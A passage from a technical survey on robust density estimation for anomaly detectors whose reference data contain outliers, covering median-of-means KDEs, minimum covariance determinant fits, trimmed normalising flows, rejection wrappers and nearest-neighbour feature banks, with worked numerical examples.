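β ≤ 1 is the smoothness of the inlier density, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that don't depend on *n* or the outliers. The first term is the sampling noise of a single block of *n*/*S* points, and the second is the blurring caused by the bandwidth. The theorem also requires a bounded inlier density and blocks large enough for the chosen bandwidth.

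In the proof, each outlier falls in exactly one block, so at most ε*n* blocks contain outliers and at least ε*n* + 1 are clean. If the median is wrong by more than some amount at *x*, at least half the blocks must be wrong by more than that amount. Fewer than half the blocks are contaminated, so at least one clean block must be that wrong. The estimate from a clean block is an ordinary KDE on a small clean sample, and standard results limit how often it is that wrong. Allowing for such an error in any of up to *S* blocks adds the log *S* term.

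The argument does not depend on where the outliers are. Humbert and colleagues show that it also holds against an adversary who sees the clean points and replaces some of them, because changing ε*n* points changes at most ε*n* blocks.

### Blocks stay small however large the set

The condition on *S* leaves fewer than 1/(2ε) points in each block, however large the reference set is. This limit is 50 points when ε is 1 per cent, 10 at 5 per cent and 5 at 10 per cent. Extra data adds more blocks of the same size, so the median varies less, but it converges to the typical result of a KDE fitted to one small block instead of the inlier density.

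The first version of the paper, from 2020, described the convergence rate as the same as that of a KDE on clean data. The 2022 version splits the rate into two terms. Apart from constants, they are

$$\left(\varepsilon\log n\right)^{\frac{\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{2\beta+d}}$$

The second term shrinks as the set grows, but the first does so only if ε falls faster than log *n* rises. The estimate is therefore guaranteed to converge to the inlier density only if the contamination share goes to zero. *Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (Laforgue, Staerman and Clémençon, 2020) reaches the same conclusion for medians of means in general, where the guarantee stops improving if the number of outliers grows in proportion to the data. Outliers grow this way in an operating log that picks up faults at a steady rate.

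The guarantee is also weaker than the one for an ordinary KDE. With β = 1, one dimension and an ε of 5 per cent, the first term is 0.37 even without its logarithm, whereas an ordinary KDE with a suitable bandwidth can achieve a worst-case error of 0.22. Contamination shifts an ordinary KDE by about ε/*h* at most, while the noise of a block small enough for the theorem is about √(2ε/*h*), which is larger at any sensible bandwidth. However, the theorem's bound is based on the noise of a single block, and the median of many clean blocks varies much less. In practice the main drawback is a bias in the tails.

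### What happens in the worked example

The worked example has 50 outliers, so the guarantee requires at least 101 blocks, which leaves about ten points in each. Only about 23 per cent of these blocks contain a point within two bandwidths of 2.5, so the median density estimate at 2.5 is practically zero. The table gives approximate medians before normalisation.

| Blocks | Points per block | Blocks containing an outlier | Density at 2.5 | Density at 6 |
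|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary KDE) | 1,000 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.063 |
| 21 | 48 | 19 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 17 | 34 | 0.003 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 10 | 40 | 0.0004 | practically 0 |

With 101 blocks, the cluster disappears from the estimate and the detector flags inputs at 6. The estimated density at 2.5 is also about 50 times too low. With the old threshold of 4.06, the detector would flag inliers beyond about ±2.1, which is 3 to 4 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent. Resetting the threshold on clean calibration data corrects most of this problem, as it does with Hampel's weights.

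With 21 blocks, the estimated density in the tail is nearly right, but about nine blocks in ten contain an outlier. The median block contains two, so the detector accepts inputs at 6, as it does with the ordinary KDE. An intermediate number of blocks gives poor estimates at both points. With 60 blocks, the median block at 6 contains one outlier among 17 points, which gives a slightly higher density than the ordinary KDE. The tail at 2.5 has already lost most of its density.

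The limit in practice is a little looser than the theorem suggests, because a random split puts some outliers in the same block. *K-bMOM* (2020), which applies the same idea to clustering with randomly drawn blocks, requires only that a typical block be more likely clean than not:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{n/S}>\tfrac12$$

At an ε of 5 per cent, this allows blocks of up to 13 points instead of nine or ten. At 13, a single split has only about an even chance of working, so an operator would want somewhat smaller blocks.

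By the same arithmetic, the method also discards some inliers. With ten points per block, any isolated region with less than about 7 per cent of the reference set is empty in most blocks, so its median density is near zero. In the earlier example, the method would discard the legitimate operating state at −6, which has 5 per cent of the readings, along with the fault at 6. More generally, blocks small enough for the guarantee to hold remove any isolated group whose share of the reference set is below roughly 1.4ε.

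A wider bandwidth improves the estimate in the tails. Humbert and colleagues chose *h* by cross-validation for the ordinary KDE and used it for all the estimators, although under their theory *h* should be larger when the blocks are smaller. In the worked example, *h* = 0.3 is too narrow for blocks of ten to satisfy the condition used in the proof. Raising it to 0.7 increases the median at 2.5 to about 0.03, above the true density of 0.018, while the median at 6 stays close to zero. At that bandwidth, however, the ordinary KDE also narrowly flags inputs at 6, because its density there is 0.028 and the threshold for 1 per cent false alarms is about 0.034.

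### Only nearby outliers matter

An outlier at 6 has no effect on the density estimate at −2, so a block that contains it can still give a good estimate there. *Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* (Wen, Betken and Huang, 2025) uses this to justify larger blocks. It replaces the KDE in each block with a forest, which averages density estimates from many random partitions of the space into boxes. Each partition estimates the density from the number of points per box. Only outliers that share a box with *x* affect the estimate at *x*, so *S* need only exceed twice the number of these local outliers.

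The gain depends on how the outliers are arranged. With five features, a density with bounded slope and an ε of 5 per cent, the theory allows blocks of about 800 points, ignoring constants, if the outliers have a bounded density, but only about 20 if they all take a few repeated values. In the second case, all the outliers can be local to the same *x*, as they are at 6 in the worked example. The method allows much larger blocks when the contamination is diffuse, which is when a detector needs the least help, but hardly any larger when it is tightly clustered. Like the median-of-means KDE, the method is proved to converge to the inlier density only if ε goes to zero.

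Their simulations suggest that the worst-case limit on block size is often too cautious for estimating the density. With 500 points and moderately concentrated outliers, average error was lowest with blocks of about 50 points at an ε of 10 per cent, 25 at 20 per cent and 5 at 40 per cent. Under the guarantee for arbitrary outliers, the blocks could have had at most 4, 2 and 1 points respectively. However, a block size that gives a low average error can still leave a cluster of outliers in the estimate.

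### A better fit without a better detector

Humbert and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated data with 1,000 inliers, half around 0 and half around 6, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. They added outliers in four patterns, with ε from 5 to 50 per cent, and measured the fit by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two densities. They compared it with the ordinary KDE, the robust KDE and the scaled-and-projected KDE.

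| Outliers | Density fit of the median-of-means KDE | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from −3 to 9 | Good | No better than the other methods |
| A group around 3, as wide as the inlier groups | Good | Follows the density fit |
| A very narrow group at 3 | Good | Follows the density fit |
| A very narrow group at 0, on an inlier peak | Good | Very poor for every method |

The scaled-and-projected KDE performed poorly on every outlier pattern except the even spread, for which it was designed. The robust KDE did better but failed when the outliers sat on an inlier peak, because it gives less weight to sparse regions, and in that case those regions contained inliers.

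In the first and last rows, the density estimate improves but detection does not. Humbert and colleagues explain the first row by noting that evenly spread outliers lie either far from the inliers, where every method detects them, or among the inliers, where none can. As shown earlier, such contamination also leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. In the last row, the outliers lie where the inlier density is highest, so even the exact density would have an AUROC close to zero, and fitting the density better moves a method's AUROC towards that value.

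In the worked example, the ordinary KDE misplaces roughly 6 per cent of the probability relative to the true inlier density, and the median over 101 blocks misplaces roughly 5 per cent. The two are about equally accurate by this measure, but only the median detects inputs at 6. An average error over the whole density is therefore a poor guide to detection unless one knows where the error lies.

Humbert and colleagues used six real classification datasets with 150 to 5,300 points and 2 to 64 features, treating one class as outliers and mixing it in at 5 to 50 per cent. The median-of-means KDE generally matched or beat its competitors on AUROC, including on the two datasets with the most features. They also tried removing a share ε of the points, chosen by lowest estimated density or by an isolation forest, before fitting an ordinary KDE. On the simulated data, this fitted the density less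 well than the robust KDE or the median-of-means KDE.

These results make the method look better than it would in practice, because Humbert and colleagues chose *S* using the true density and the number of outliers, which an operator doesn't know. They tried 20 values between 1 and twice the number of outliers plus one, and kept the value with the lowest divergence from the true density. The true density is also unknown for the real datasets, but the paper gives no separate rule for choosing *S* there. The search included values smaller than the theoretical *S*, which they acknowledge may leave too few points per block for a good estimate, so some of the reported results come from settings without a guarantee.

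Wen and colleagues report that their forests beat the robust kernel methods, including the median-of-means KDE, at most contamination levels on three of the same datasets. They too searched a grid for the best settings, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method would work for someone choosing settings without labelled outliers.

### What an adversary can still do

de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, worked out how much error remains when an adversary inspects the data and replaces a share ε of it. They studied the mean of a single quantity, but a KDE at a fixed *x* is also a mean, namely of the heights at *x* of all the bumps. The error that more data cannot remove depends on the distribution of the quantity:

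| Distribution | Remaining error of the median of means | At ε = 5% | Number of blocks it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any with finite variance | √ε | 0.22 | proportional to ε*n* |
| Light tails | ε^(2/3) | 0.14 | proportional to ε^(2/3)*n* |
| Symmetric, including the normal | ε | 0.05 | a fixed share of *n* |

The errors are in standard deviations and leave out constant factors. In the first and last cases, no estimator can improve on the median of means by more than a constant factor. For light tails, other estimators can do better. When the tails are as light as a normal distribution's, a trimmed mean, which limits the effect of the most extreme values, can reduce the error to about ε√log(1/ε), or 0.09 when ε is 5 per cent.

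The shortfall arises because the block means can have a skewed distribution. Each block mean is right on average, but the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and averaging over small blocks does little to reduce the skew. Larger blocks reduce it more but give each outlier more influence. de Juan and Mazuelas prove that for some light-tailed distributions the error is at least of order ε^(2/3), whatever the number of blocks. In simulations with a half-normal distribution, in which the adversary replaced the largest values with copies of the smallest, the error was at best of that order.

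Bump heights are bounded, so they have light tails, but far from the centre they are extremely skewed. In the worked example, their skewness is about 1 at the input 0 and nearly 8 at 2.5, where most reference points contribute nothing and a few contribute a lot. A density-based detector sets its threshold far from the centre, where this skewness makes conditions unfavourable for the median of means. The right number of blocks also differs between the centre and the tails of the density, but a single split uses the same number everywhere.

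### Choosing the number of blocks without the truth

Two theoretical papers, *Learning from MOM's principles* (2017) and *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019), adapt Lepski's method, described earlier for bandwidths, to choose *S* from the data. The operator starts with many blocks and gradually reduces the number. Each estimate has a margin of error, and the operator stops when the margins no longer overlap, because that suggests outliers have distorted the median.

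This works less well for a density, because the margins have to allow for the bias of the median, which depends on the unknown inlier density. In the worked example, the estimate at 2.5 rises from 0.0004 to 0.016 between 101 and 21 blocks because the median is recovering the tail, and the estimate at 6 rises because the cluster is reappearing. A comparison with narrow margins would stop in both cases. Choosing the bandwidth from the data at the same time adds a further difficulty, since Liu and Gao showed that no method can adapt to both an unknown ε and an unknown smoothness. The method may also need a limit on the number of outliers in advance. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) searches only values of *S* that are at least eight times that number.

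Choosing *S* by how well the estimate predicts held-out reference points would be worse. Those points include the same outliers, so an estimate would score better for keeping the cluster. In the worked example, the ordinary KDE would score best by a wide margin.

A more practical procedure starts with an audit. If someone checks 300 of the 1,000 reference points at random and finds no outliers, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the whole set contains fewer than ten, and 21 blocks of 48 points satisfy the guarantee. If the audit can only limit outliers to 5 per cent of the set, the minimum is 101 blocks. Laforgue and colleagues advise using an overestimate when ε is unknown and suggest several formulas that add a safety margin. At 5 per cent, these give between 123 and 550 blocks for 1,000 points, or between eight and two points per block. Blocks at the small end of that range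 would ruin a detector's density estimate in the tails, so tightening the limit by hand is more useful than adding a large margin.

The operator next picks a bandwidth suited to the block size and fits the estimator with that number of blocks, then with half as many, and so on down to one. Humbert and colleagues note that the result depends on the random split and suggest averaging the estimates from several splits. This makes the curve smoother but takes more computation. For each number of blocks, the operator sets the threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean calibration data and lists the reference points the detector would flag.

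The points worth inspecting are those that the detector flags with many blocks but passes with few. In the worked example, with *h* = 0.3, these are mainly the 50 points around 6. As with the points that Hampel's loss flags, someone who knows the process has to identify the group. The operator deletes the group if it is a fault and keeps it if it is a rare operating state. In either case, the operator can then refit with fewer blocks, provided no other suspicious group remains. If nobody can identify the group, keeping the larger number of blocks means accepting an alarm whenever similar points occur.

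The procedure fails if the audit misses outliers that look normal to the person checking, because *S* will then be too small from the start. This is most likely with a planted group that is hard to recognise. The blocks may then produce the same wrong result at every step of the comparison, and their agreement would look like evidence that the reference set is clean.

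## Fitting Gaussian, neural and nearest-neighbour densities to contaminated data

Down-weighting and medians over blocks both build on the KDE, which is impractical for embeddings with several hundred dimensions. The usual alternatives are a single normal distribution, a neural density model and a bank of stored features. Outliers in the fitting set can spoil these too, but in different ways and at very different values of ε.

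### How outliers widen a normal distribution

A fitted normal distribution consists of a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The usual anomaly score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$M(z)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)=\sum_i\frac{\big(u_i^{\top}(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

which equals twice the negative log density plus a constant. The uᵢ are directions along which the features are uncorrelated, and λᵢ is the variance along each. As *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out, dividing by the variance gives the most weight to directions in which the inliers vary least. Outliers that are only slightly displaced along such a direction can multiply its variance and so hide faults that would show up there.

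In the worked example, the 50 outliers around 6 move the fitted Gaussian's mean from 0 to 0.3 and raise its standard deviation from 1 to 1.63, so an input at 6 is 3.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 6. A detector with a clean calibration set still flags this input, and would do so until ε reached about 30 per cent, because a single Gaussian can't form a separate peak over the outliers. The KDE fails at an ε of about 1.5 per cent because it can form that peak.

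This protection weakens as the number of features grows. A tight cluster stretches the covariance towards itself, so its squared distance can't exceed

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

however far away it is. At an ε of 5 per cent the limit is 19. The average of *M* over the fitting set always equals the number of features, so with 20 features a cluster of near-identical outliers scores as more normal than the average inlier. If the outliers vary among themselves as much as the inliers do, their scores are higher, but with 512 features the ordinary variation swamps the difference. The AUROC for such outliers is then at most about 0.66, even if they are so far away that a clean fit would separate them perfectly.

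Statisticians call this effect masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows it in 13 chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance flag none of the wines, while distances based on a robust fit clearly flag seven. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes the same problem in image features, where outlying training points shorten the distance to OOD inputs that lie in the same direction.

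### Fitting the tightest majority

The robust fit in the wine example is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). It uses only the *m* of the *n* points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the squared volume of the ellipsoid that the points fill, so MCD selects the most compact majority. It then enlarges the covariance by a constant factor to make up for the missing tails. With *m* = 750 in the worked example, it estimates a standard deviation of about 1.07, which puts 6 at 5.6 standard deviations from the mean.

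Trying every subset is infeasible, so the standard algorithm improves a starting subset step by step. It computes the subset's mean and covariance, measures every point's distance from that fit, and takes the *m* nearest points as the next subset. The covariance determinant never rises, but the algorithm can still settle on a poor subset, so it makes many random starts and keeps the best result. Each start uses one point more than there are features, because small samples are more likely to be free of outliers. At an ε of 5 per cent, 57 per cent of such starts contain no outliers with ten features, but only about four in a trillion do with 512. A later version avoids random starts by computing six preliminary estimates directly from the data.

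Setting *m* to about half of *n* lets the fit tolerate almost 50 per cent contamination, but it uses clean data inefficiently. Hubert and colleagues report that with two features the resulting variance estimates are only 6 per cent as efficient as ordinary ones, so they need about 17 times as many points for the same precision. Refitting to all points within the distance that should contain 97.5 per cent of inliers raises the efficiency to 45.5 per cent with two features and 82 per cent with ten. They also recommend more than five points per feature, or over 2,560 points for a 512-number embedding. A regularised version, which blends the covariance with a fixed target matrix, works with fewer points than features, and they report good results in simulations with up to 1,000 features.

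*A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) states that the minimum covariance determinant method assumes most points come from a distribution with a single peak. The method can therefore discard rare operating states, as Hampel's loss does. It also tolerates fewer outliers when many records share an exact value. If a fifth of the records contain the same frozen reading, a fit to half the data can withstand other outliers in only about 30 per cent of the records, instead of 50.

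Discarding whole records also makes little sense if the errors affect single readings. If each of 512 readings has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, more than 99 per cent of records contain an error, leaving no clean majority. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) therefore offers two versions of the MCD for deep features, one for unreliable records and one for unreliable entries. The second suits tables of sensor readings, but it suits embeddings less well because an error in the raw input usually changes many features at once.

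### What high-dimensional robust statistics adds

An estimator that handles each feature separately accumulates error. If it is off by 0.05 standard deviations in each of 512 features, the estimated mean is off by 0.05 × √512 ≈ 1.1 in total. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes algorithms that avoid this for a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. At an ε of 5 per cent, their total error stays within a constant factor of 0.09, the error of a trimmed mean for a single quantity. This holds in any number of dimensions, even against an adversary who sees the data.

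Many of these algorithms work by filtering. Outliers that shift the mean substantially must also add variance in the direction of the shift. The algorithm finds the direction with the most excess variance, removes or down-weights points far out along it, and repeats until no direction has too much variance. Unlike an estimator that scores points one at a time, it can catch a group of outliers that all lie on the same side, even when none of them is unusually far away.

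Estimating a full covariance is difficult because it requires a large sample. The algorithm in *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation* (2019) needs about *d*²/ε² points for *d* features, ignoring constants and logarithms. At an ε of 5 per cent, that is 40,000 points for ten features and 100 million for 512. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that the first algorithms of this kind needed too much data to be practical and tolerated very few outliers, and shows that filtering also works under weaker assumptions. For a reference set of a few thousand points, the regularised MCD or a shorter list of features is still more realistic.

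### Why a flexible model learns the outliers

A normalising flow can shape its density around any group of points, and doing so raises the likelihood it is trained to maximise. If a model fits the worked example's inliers perfectly but not the outlier cluster, the outliers have an average log density of −18.9. Moving 5 per cent of the model's probability to a narrow bump at 6 raises that average to −2.1. The total log density of the 50 outliers rises by about 840, while that of the 950 inliers falls by only about 49.

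The individual training steps favour outliers too. Each point pulls the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{p_\theta(x)}\,\frac{\partial p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}$$

so a point with a very low density can pull very hard. Liu, Tan and Zhou (2022), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection by Robust Density Estimation*, use this to justify trimming. At every step, their RobustRealNVP computes the density of each point in the current batch, discards the share ε with the lowest densities, and updates the flow using the rest.

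They tested trimming on points arranged in two crescents, with an ε of 5 per cent. Trimming was enough when the outliers were scattered, but when they formed a tight cluster, the flow still fitted them. They therefore also limited how steep the flow can be by using spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix in the flow's inner networks so that it can't stretch any vector by more than a chosen factor. With both trimming and this limit, the flow no longer fitted the cluster.

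Their proof offers less protection than this result suggests. It shows that training ends near a point where the gradient on clean data would be small, but the density at that point need not be the clean one. It also relies on a limit on how fast the density changes with the model's *parameters*, whereas spectral normalisation limits how fast the flow changes with its *input*. As the triangular cluster showed earlier, 5 per cent of the points can form a bump no steeper than the inlier density, so a smoothness limit that allows the inlier density can also allow the bump.

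The AUROCs that Liu and colleagues report on 16 tabular datasets average 0.854 for RobustRealNVP, 0.816 for the plain flow and 0.841 for an isolation forest. Two of the datasets account for about 60 per cent of the gain over the plain flow. They also tested CIFAR-10 photographs at an ε of 10 per cent, using features from VGG19, an ImageNet-trained network. The average gain was only 0.012 when the outliers came from many classes and 0.013 when they came from one. The steepness limit is meant to handle clustered outliers, but the average AUROC in the one-class test was only 0.68, with 0.46 when cats were the normal class and 0.50 when dogs were.

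### Discounting unlikely points instead of dropping them

A softer approach keeps every point but reduces the influence of unlikely ones. The density power divergence, a standard robust alternative to the log-likelihood, multiplies each point's usual influence by its density under the current fit, raised to a power *b*. With *b* = 0.5 and a standard normal fit, a point at 6 gets about 1/8,000 of the multiplier at 0, and a point at 2 gets 37 per cent of it. The cluster then does little to shift the model towards it, and the method doesn't require a value for ε.

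The operator has to choose *b* instead, which gets harder with more features. For 512 independent normal features, the log densities of inliers have a standard deviation of 16. With *b* = 0.5, an inlier whose log density is one standard deviation below average gets about 1/3,000 of the average inlier's multiplier, so a few very dense inliers would determine the fit. A much smaller *b* avoids this but also discounts the outliers less.

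Models that reconstruct their input and use the error as an anomaly score can similarly limit the influence of large errors. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Anomaly Detection with Adaptive and Aggressive Rejection for Contaminated Training Data*, using the pseudo-Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared loss for large errors. For an autoencoder fitted to handwritten digits at an ε of 10 per cent, the AUROC was 0.859, slightly below the 0.866 obtained with the squared loss. The pseudo-Huber loss reduces the influence of outliers but does not remove it, so the model can still learn them over a long training run.

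### Wrappers that estimate ε during training

RobustRealNVP modifies one type of model and needs a value for ε in advance. *Beyond Clean Training Data* (Li, Kang and Kim, 2025) proposes a wrapper that estimates ε itself and works with almost any trainable detector. Every training point starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the wrapper scores the points, updates its estimate of ε and computes new weights, which fall from 1 for clear inliers to 0 for clear outliers along a smooth curve centred on the estimated boundary between them. The weights approach this curve gradually because early scores are unreliable. Training stops when the estimate of ε settles. For detectors that also learn from examples of anomalies, the weights can fall to −1, so that the model learns to push suspected outliers away.

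The table gives AUROCs for telling handwritten letters from digits with a variational autoencoder, which learns an approximate density. Iterative anomaly detection (IAD) is an older wrapper that places the boundary at the median score, as if half the data were outliers.

| ε | No wrapper | IAD | Wrapper that estimates ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.781 | 0.856 | 0.914 |
| 2% | 0.757 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
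| 5% | 0.592 | 0.765 | 0.824 |
| 10% | 0.521 | 0.659 | 0.698 |

With clean data the same model scores 1.00, so even 1 per cent of letters among the digits lowers the score greatly, and the wrapper recovers only part of the loss. The wrapper estimates ε much better than it detects outliers, since knowing the proportion of outliers doesn't identify which points they are. At a true ε of 5 per cent, the estimate is within about 0.7 percentage points, but the AUROC is only 0.824.

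Some of these estimates are hard to explain. When the normal images are CIFAR-10 photographs and the outliers are faces, the AUROC is 0.62 at an ε of 1 per cent, so the scores of the two groups overlap heavily. *Beyond Clean Training Data* nevertheless reports an estimate of ε within about 0.05 percentage points of the truth. The reference set doesn't determine ε without assumptions about the outliers, and *FlexUOD* (2025) argues that choosing a threshold is ill-posed without some knowledge of how the scores are distributed. An operator should probably not expect the same accuracy on new data.

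### Rejecting more than the estimated share

Lee and colleagues take a different route to a cut-off. Their method, adaptive and aggressive rejection, first discards every point in a batch whose score exceeds

$$\text{median}+3.5\times\frac{\text{MAD}}{0.6745}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the scores from their median. For normally distributed scores, this is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. After 15 passes through the data, the method also fits two bell curves to the scores, one for inliers and one for outliers. It finds the score at which the curves cross and the score 2.5 standard deviations above the inlier mean, and takes the higher of the two. Points between this value and the first cut-off keep a weight of 0.1. The share of rejected points thus follows from the shape of the score distribution, and the method never needs an explicit estimate of ε.

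"Aggressive" here means rejecting 5 to 10 percentage points more than the true ε, which was found to work better than rejecting exactly ε. Some outliers score lower than some inliers, so removing exactly ε of the points leaves outliers behind. The benefit can be small. With the digit 6 as the normal class and an ε of 10 per cent, rejecting 20 per cent instead of 10 raised the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.936.

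Lee and colleagues support this with a proof that the best cut-off τ satisfies

$$\frac{s_n(\tau)}{s_a(\tau)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[s_n]}{\mathbb{E}[s_a]}$$

where *sₙ* and *sₐ* are the densities of inlier and outlier scores, and the right side compares their mean scores. ε doesn't appear in this formula, because their criterion compares the share of inlier scores kept with the share of outlier scores kept. The formula therefore recommends the same cut-off at an ε of 0.1 per cent as at 20 per cent, although in the first case it might sacrifice hundreds of inliers for each outlier. The lower limit of 2.5 standard deviations is there to prevent this.

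Their experiments with fixed rejection rates show what a wrong guess costs. The outliers came from the other classes of the same image collection.

| Detector and normal images | Clean data, rejecting none | Clean data, rejecting 20% | ε = 20%, rejecting 10% | ε = 20%, rejecting 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, digits | 0.933 | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.849 |
| Autoencoder with a memory, digits | 0.928 | 0.882 | 0.809 | 0.819 |
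| One-class network, clothing | 0.924 | 0.910 | 0.839 | 0.877 |

Overestimating ε on clean data lowers the score by 0.013 to 0.046, and guessing half the true value lowers it by 0.010 to 0.038. Adaptive rejection loses only 0.004 or 0.005 on clean data in these three cases. At an ε of 20 per cent it scores 0.850, 0.833 and 0.876, which roughly matches or beats the correct fixed rate. Its main advantage is that the operator need not know whether the data are clean. RobustRealNVP also seems fairly tolerant of a wrong guess. With a true ε of 10 per cent, Liu and colleagues varied the assumed value from 5 to 20 per cent and found stable results in most settings.

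A trusted sample makes the choice less dependent on the shape of the scores. *A Median Perspective on Unlabeled Data for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) computes the average gradient that labelled normal data produce in a classifier. It then treats unlabelled points as candidate outliers if removing them brings the median gradient of the remaining points closest to that average. The method needs labelled normal data, but it doesn't rely only on high scores to identify contamination.

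### Do models learn the inliers first?

Trimming, reweighting and rejection all use the partly trained model to decide how much each point should count. They work only if the model assigns outliers low density before it has learned to fit them. Once it has fitted a cluster of outliers, that cluster keeps its weight, as a large cluster does in a down-weighted KDE, and later rounds of training reinforce the error.

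Kim and Kim (2026), in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?*, prove that the premise can hold for a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer. If the inliers form compact groups and outliers are a limited share of each group, then for part of training every inlier has a lower error than every sufficiently distant outlier. This period lasts longer when the outliers are few, the inlier groups are tight and similar in size, and the model's initialization contains some information about where the groups are.

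They measured this stretch in simulations with 2,000 points in three groups by counting the passes through the data during which the AUROC stayed at or above 0.9.

| What changed | Passes with AUROC ≥ 0.9 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3% outliers | 391 | 0.968 |
| 25% outliers | 94 | 0.929 |
| Tight inlier groups (standard deviation 1) | 372 | 0.975 |
| Loose inlier groups (standard deviation 4) | 193 | 0.944 |

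When the largest group had 27 times as many points as the smallest, the stretch fell from 596 passes to 462. Kim and Kim explain that the model may treat a small inlier group as outliers. These simulations scattered the outliers widely and far from every inlier group, so they give little evidence about a tight cluster of outliers, which the model may treat as another small inlier group.

The assumption that outliers have lower density than inliers fails when the outliers are easier to model. Flows fitted only to photographs of animals and vehicles gave house numbers a higher density, so a method that drops unlikely points from a mixture of the two would remove photographs first and raise ε. The tabular results of Lee and colleagues contain similar cases. They fitted detectors to 30 datasets with ε set to 20 per cent, using noisy copies of the test anomalies as contamination. Adaptive rejection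 raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.562 to 0.655, but the score stayed below 0.5 on six datasets. On two of these it was 0.131 and 0.136, so the model had learned the outliers better than the inliers and rejection had not corrected this.

Before relying on dropping unlikely points, an operator with a few known faults can check whether it would remove them. The operator adds the faults to the fitting set, trains without dropping anything, and records their scores after each pass, along with those of some hand-checked inliers. If the faults never score clearly higher than the inliers, dropping unlikely points won't remove them. If they do for a while, the operator can see from the records how early the dropping has to start. The result applies only to faults like those added, and a large hidden cluster may behave differently from a few added points.

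### When the encoder has seen the outliers too

Many detectors estimate density on features from a separate network, the encoder. Liu and colleagues used an encoder trained on ImageNet and left it unchanged, so their outliers could affect only the density model. If the encoder is trained or fine-tuned on the contaminated reference set, the outliers can also affect the encoder.

The damage can then be impossible to undo at the density stage. A one-class network, for instance, learns to map all its training inputs, including any outliers, close to one central point. Two inputs with the same features get the same score from any density on those features, so neither the MCD nor a trimmed flow can separate them. A classifier can fail in the same way if the outliers carry the labels of normal classes. *Beyond Clean Training Data* gave its outliers random labels from the normal classes, and the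 AUROC of one classifier-based detector fell from 1.00 to 0.81 at an ε of 1 per cent.

These experiments trained each network from the start on contaminated data and did not then fit a robust density to its features, so it is unknown how much such a density could recover. It is safer to start with an encoder trained on other data and use it to find and remove suspected outliers before fine-tuning it on the remaining data. The test described earlier, on a small clean sample, can determine whether the encoder's features show the relevant faults.

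### Correcting the scores of a finished detector

For a finished detector that the buyer can't retrain, Patra and Ben Taieb leave the contaminated density *p* as it is and multiply it by a factor based on outside evidence *T*(*x*), which is higher for inputs that look more normal:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{T(x)/t}}{Z}$$

*Z* makes the new density integrate to 1, and the temperature *t* sets how much the evidence counts. For a detector whose anomaly score is minus the log density, the change amounts to subtracting *T*(*x*)/*t* from the score. A very small *t* leaves only the evidence, and a very large one leaves only the original detector. The evidence can come from an engineer's rule, an image-text model such as CLIP, or an older detector such as the local outlier factor. The method requires no estimate of ε.

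They prove that the correction brings the density closer to the inlier density, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, exactly when the average of *T*/*t* over inliers exceeds log *Z*. Suppose an engineer in the worked example knows that readings beyond ±4 are almost always faults, and sets *T* to −5 there and 0 elsewhere. With *t* = 1, the average of *T*/*t* over inliers is almost zero and log *Z* is about −0.05, so the condition holds. The score of a reading of 6 rises from 2.76 to 7.76, above the threshold of 4.06.

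If the engineer sets the cutoff at ±2 instead, the average over inliers is about −0.23 and log *Z* is about −0.11, so the correction makes the density worse. Inputs at 2.1 and 6 both gain 5 points, and the detector still ranks 6 as more normal than 2.1. The engineer needs evidence that distinguishes the hidden outliers from rare inliers, which the original detector failed to do.

The evidence must also be free of the same contamination. Patra and Ben Taieb compute the local outlier factor on the inputs received in use, which avoids relying on the old reference set. But if the same fault occurs many times in one batch, the faulty inputs are close neighbours of one another and get normal scores. A physical limit or an engineer's rule doesn't have this weakness.

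### Contaminated references in a feature bank

A single outlier among a nearest-neighbour detector's stored features is enough to make similar inputs look normal, even though the detector has no density model to corrupt. Using the distance to the *k*th neighbour helps if *k* is larger than the number of similar outliers. In the worked example, the distance to the fifth neighbour is about 0.01 at 6 and 0.05 at 2, so 6 looks more normal. The distance to the 51st neighbour is about 2.8 at 6 and 0.45 at 2, so 2 correctly looks more normal. The operator again needs an upper limit on the size of a cluster of outliers, and any rare operating state with fewer than *k* points will look anomalous.

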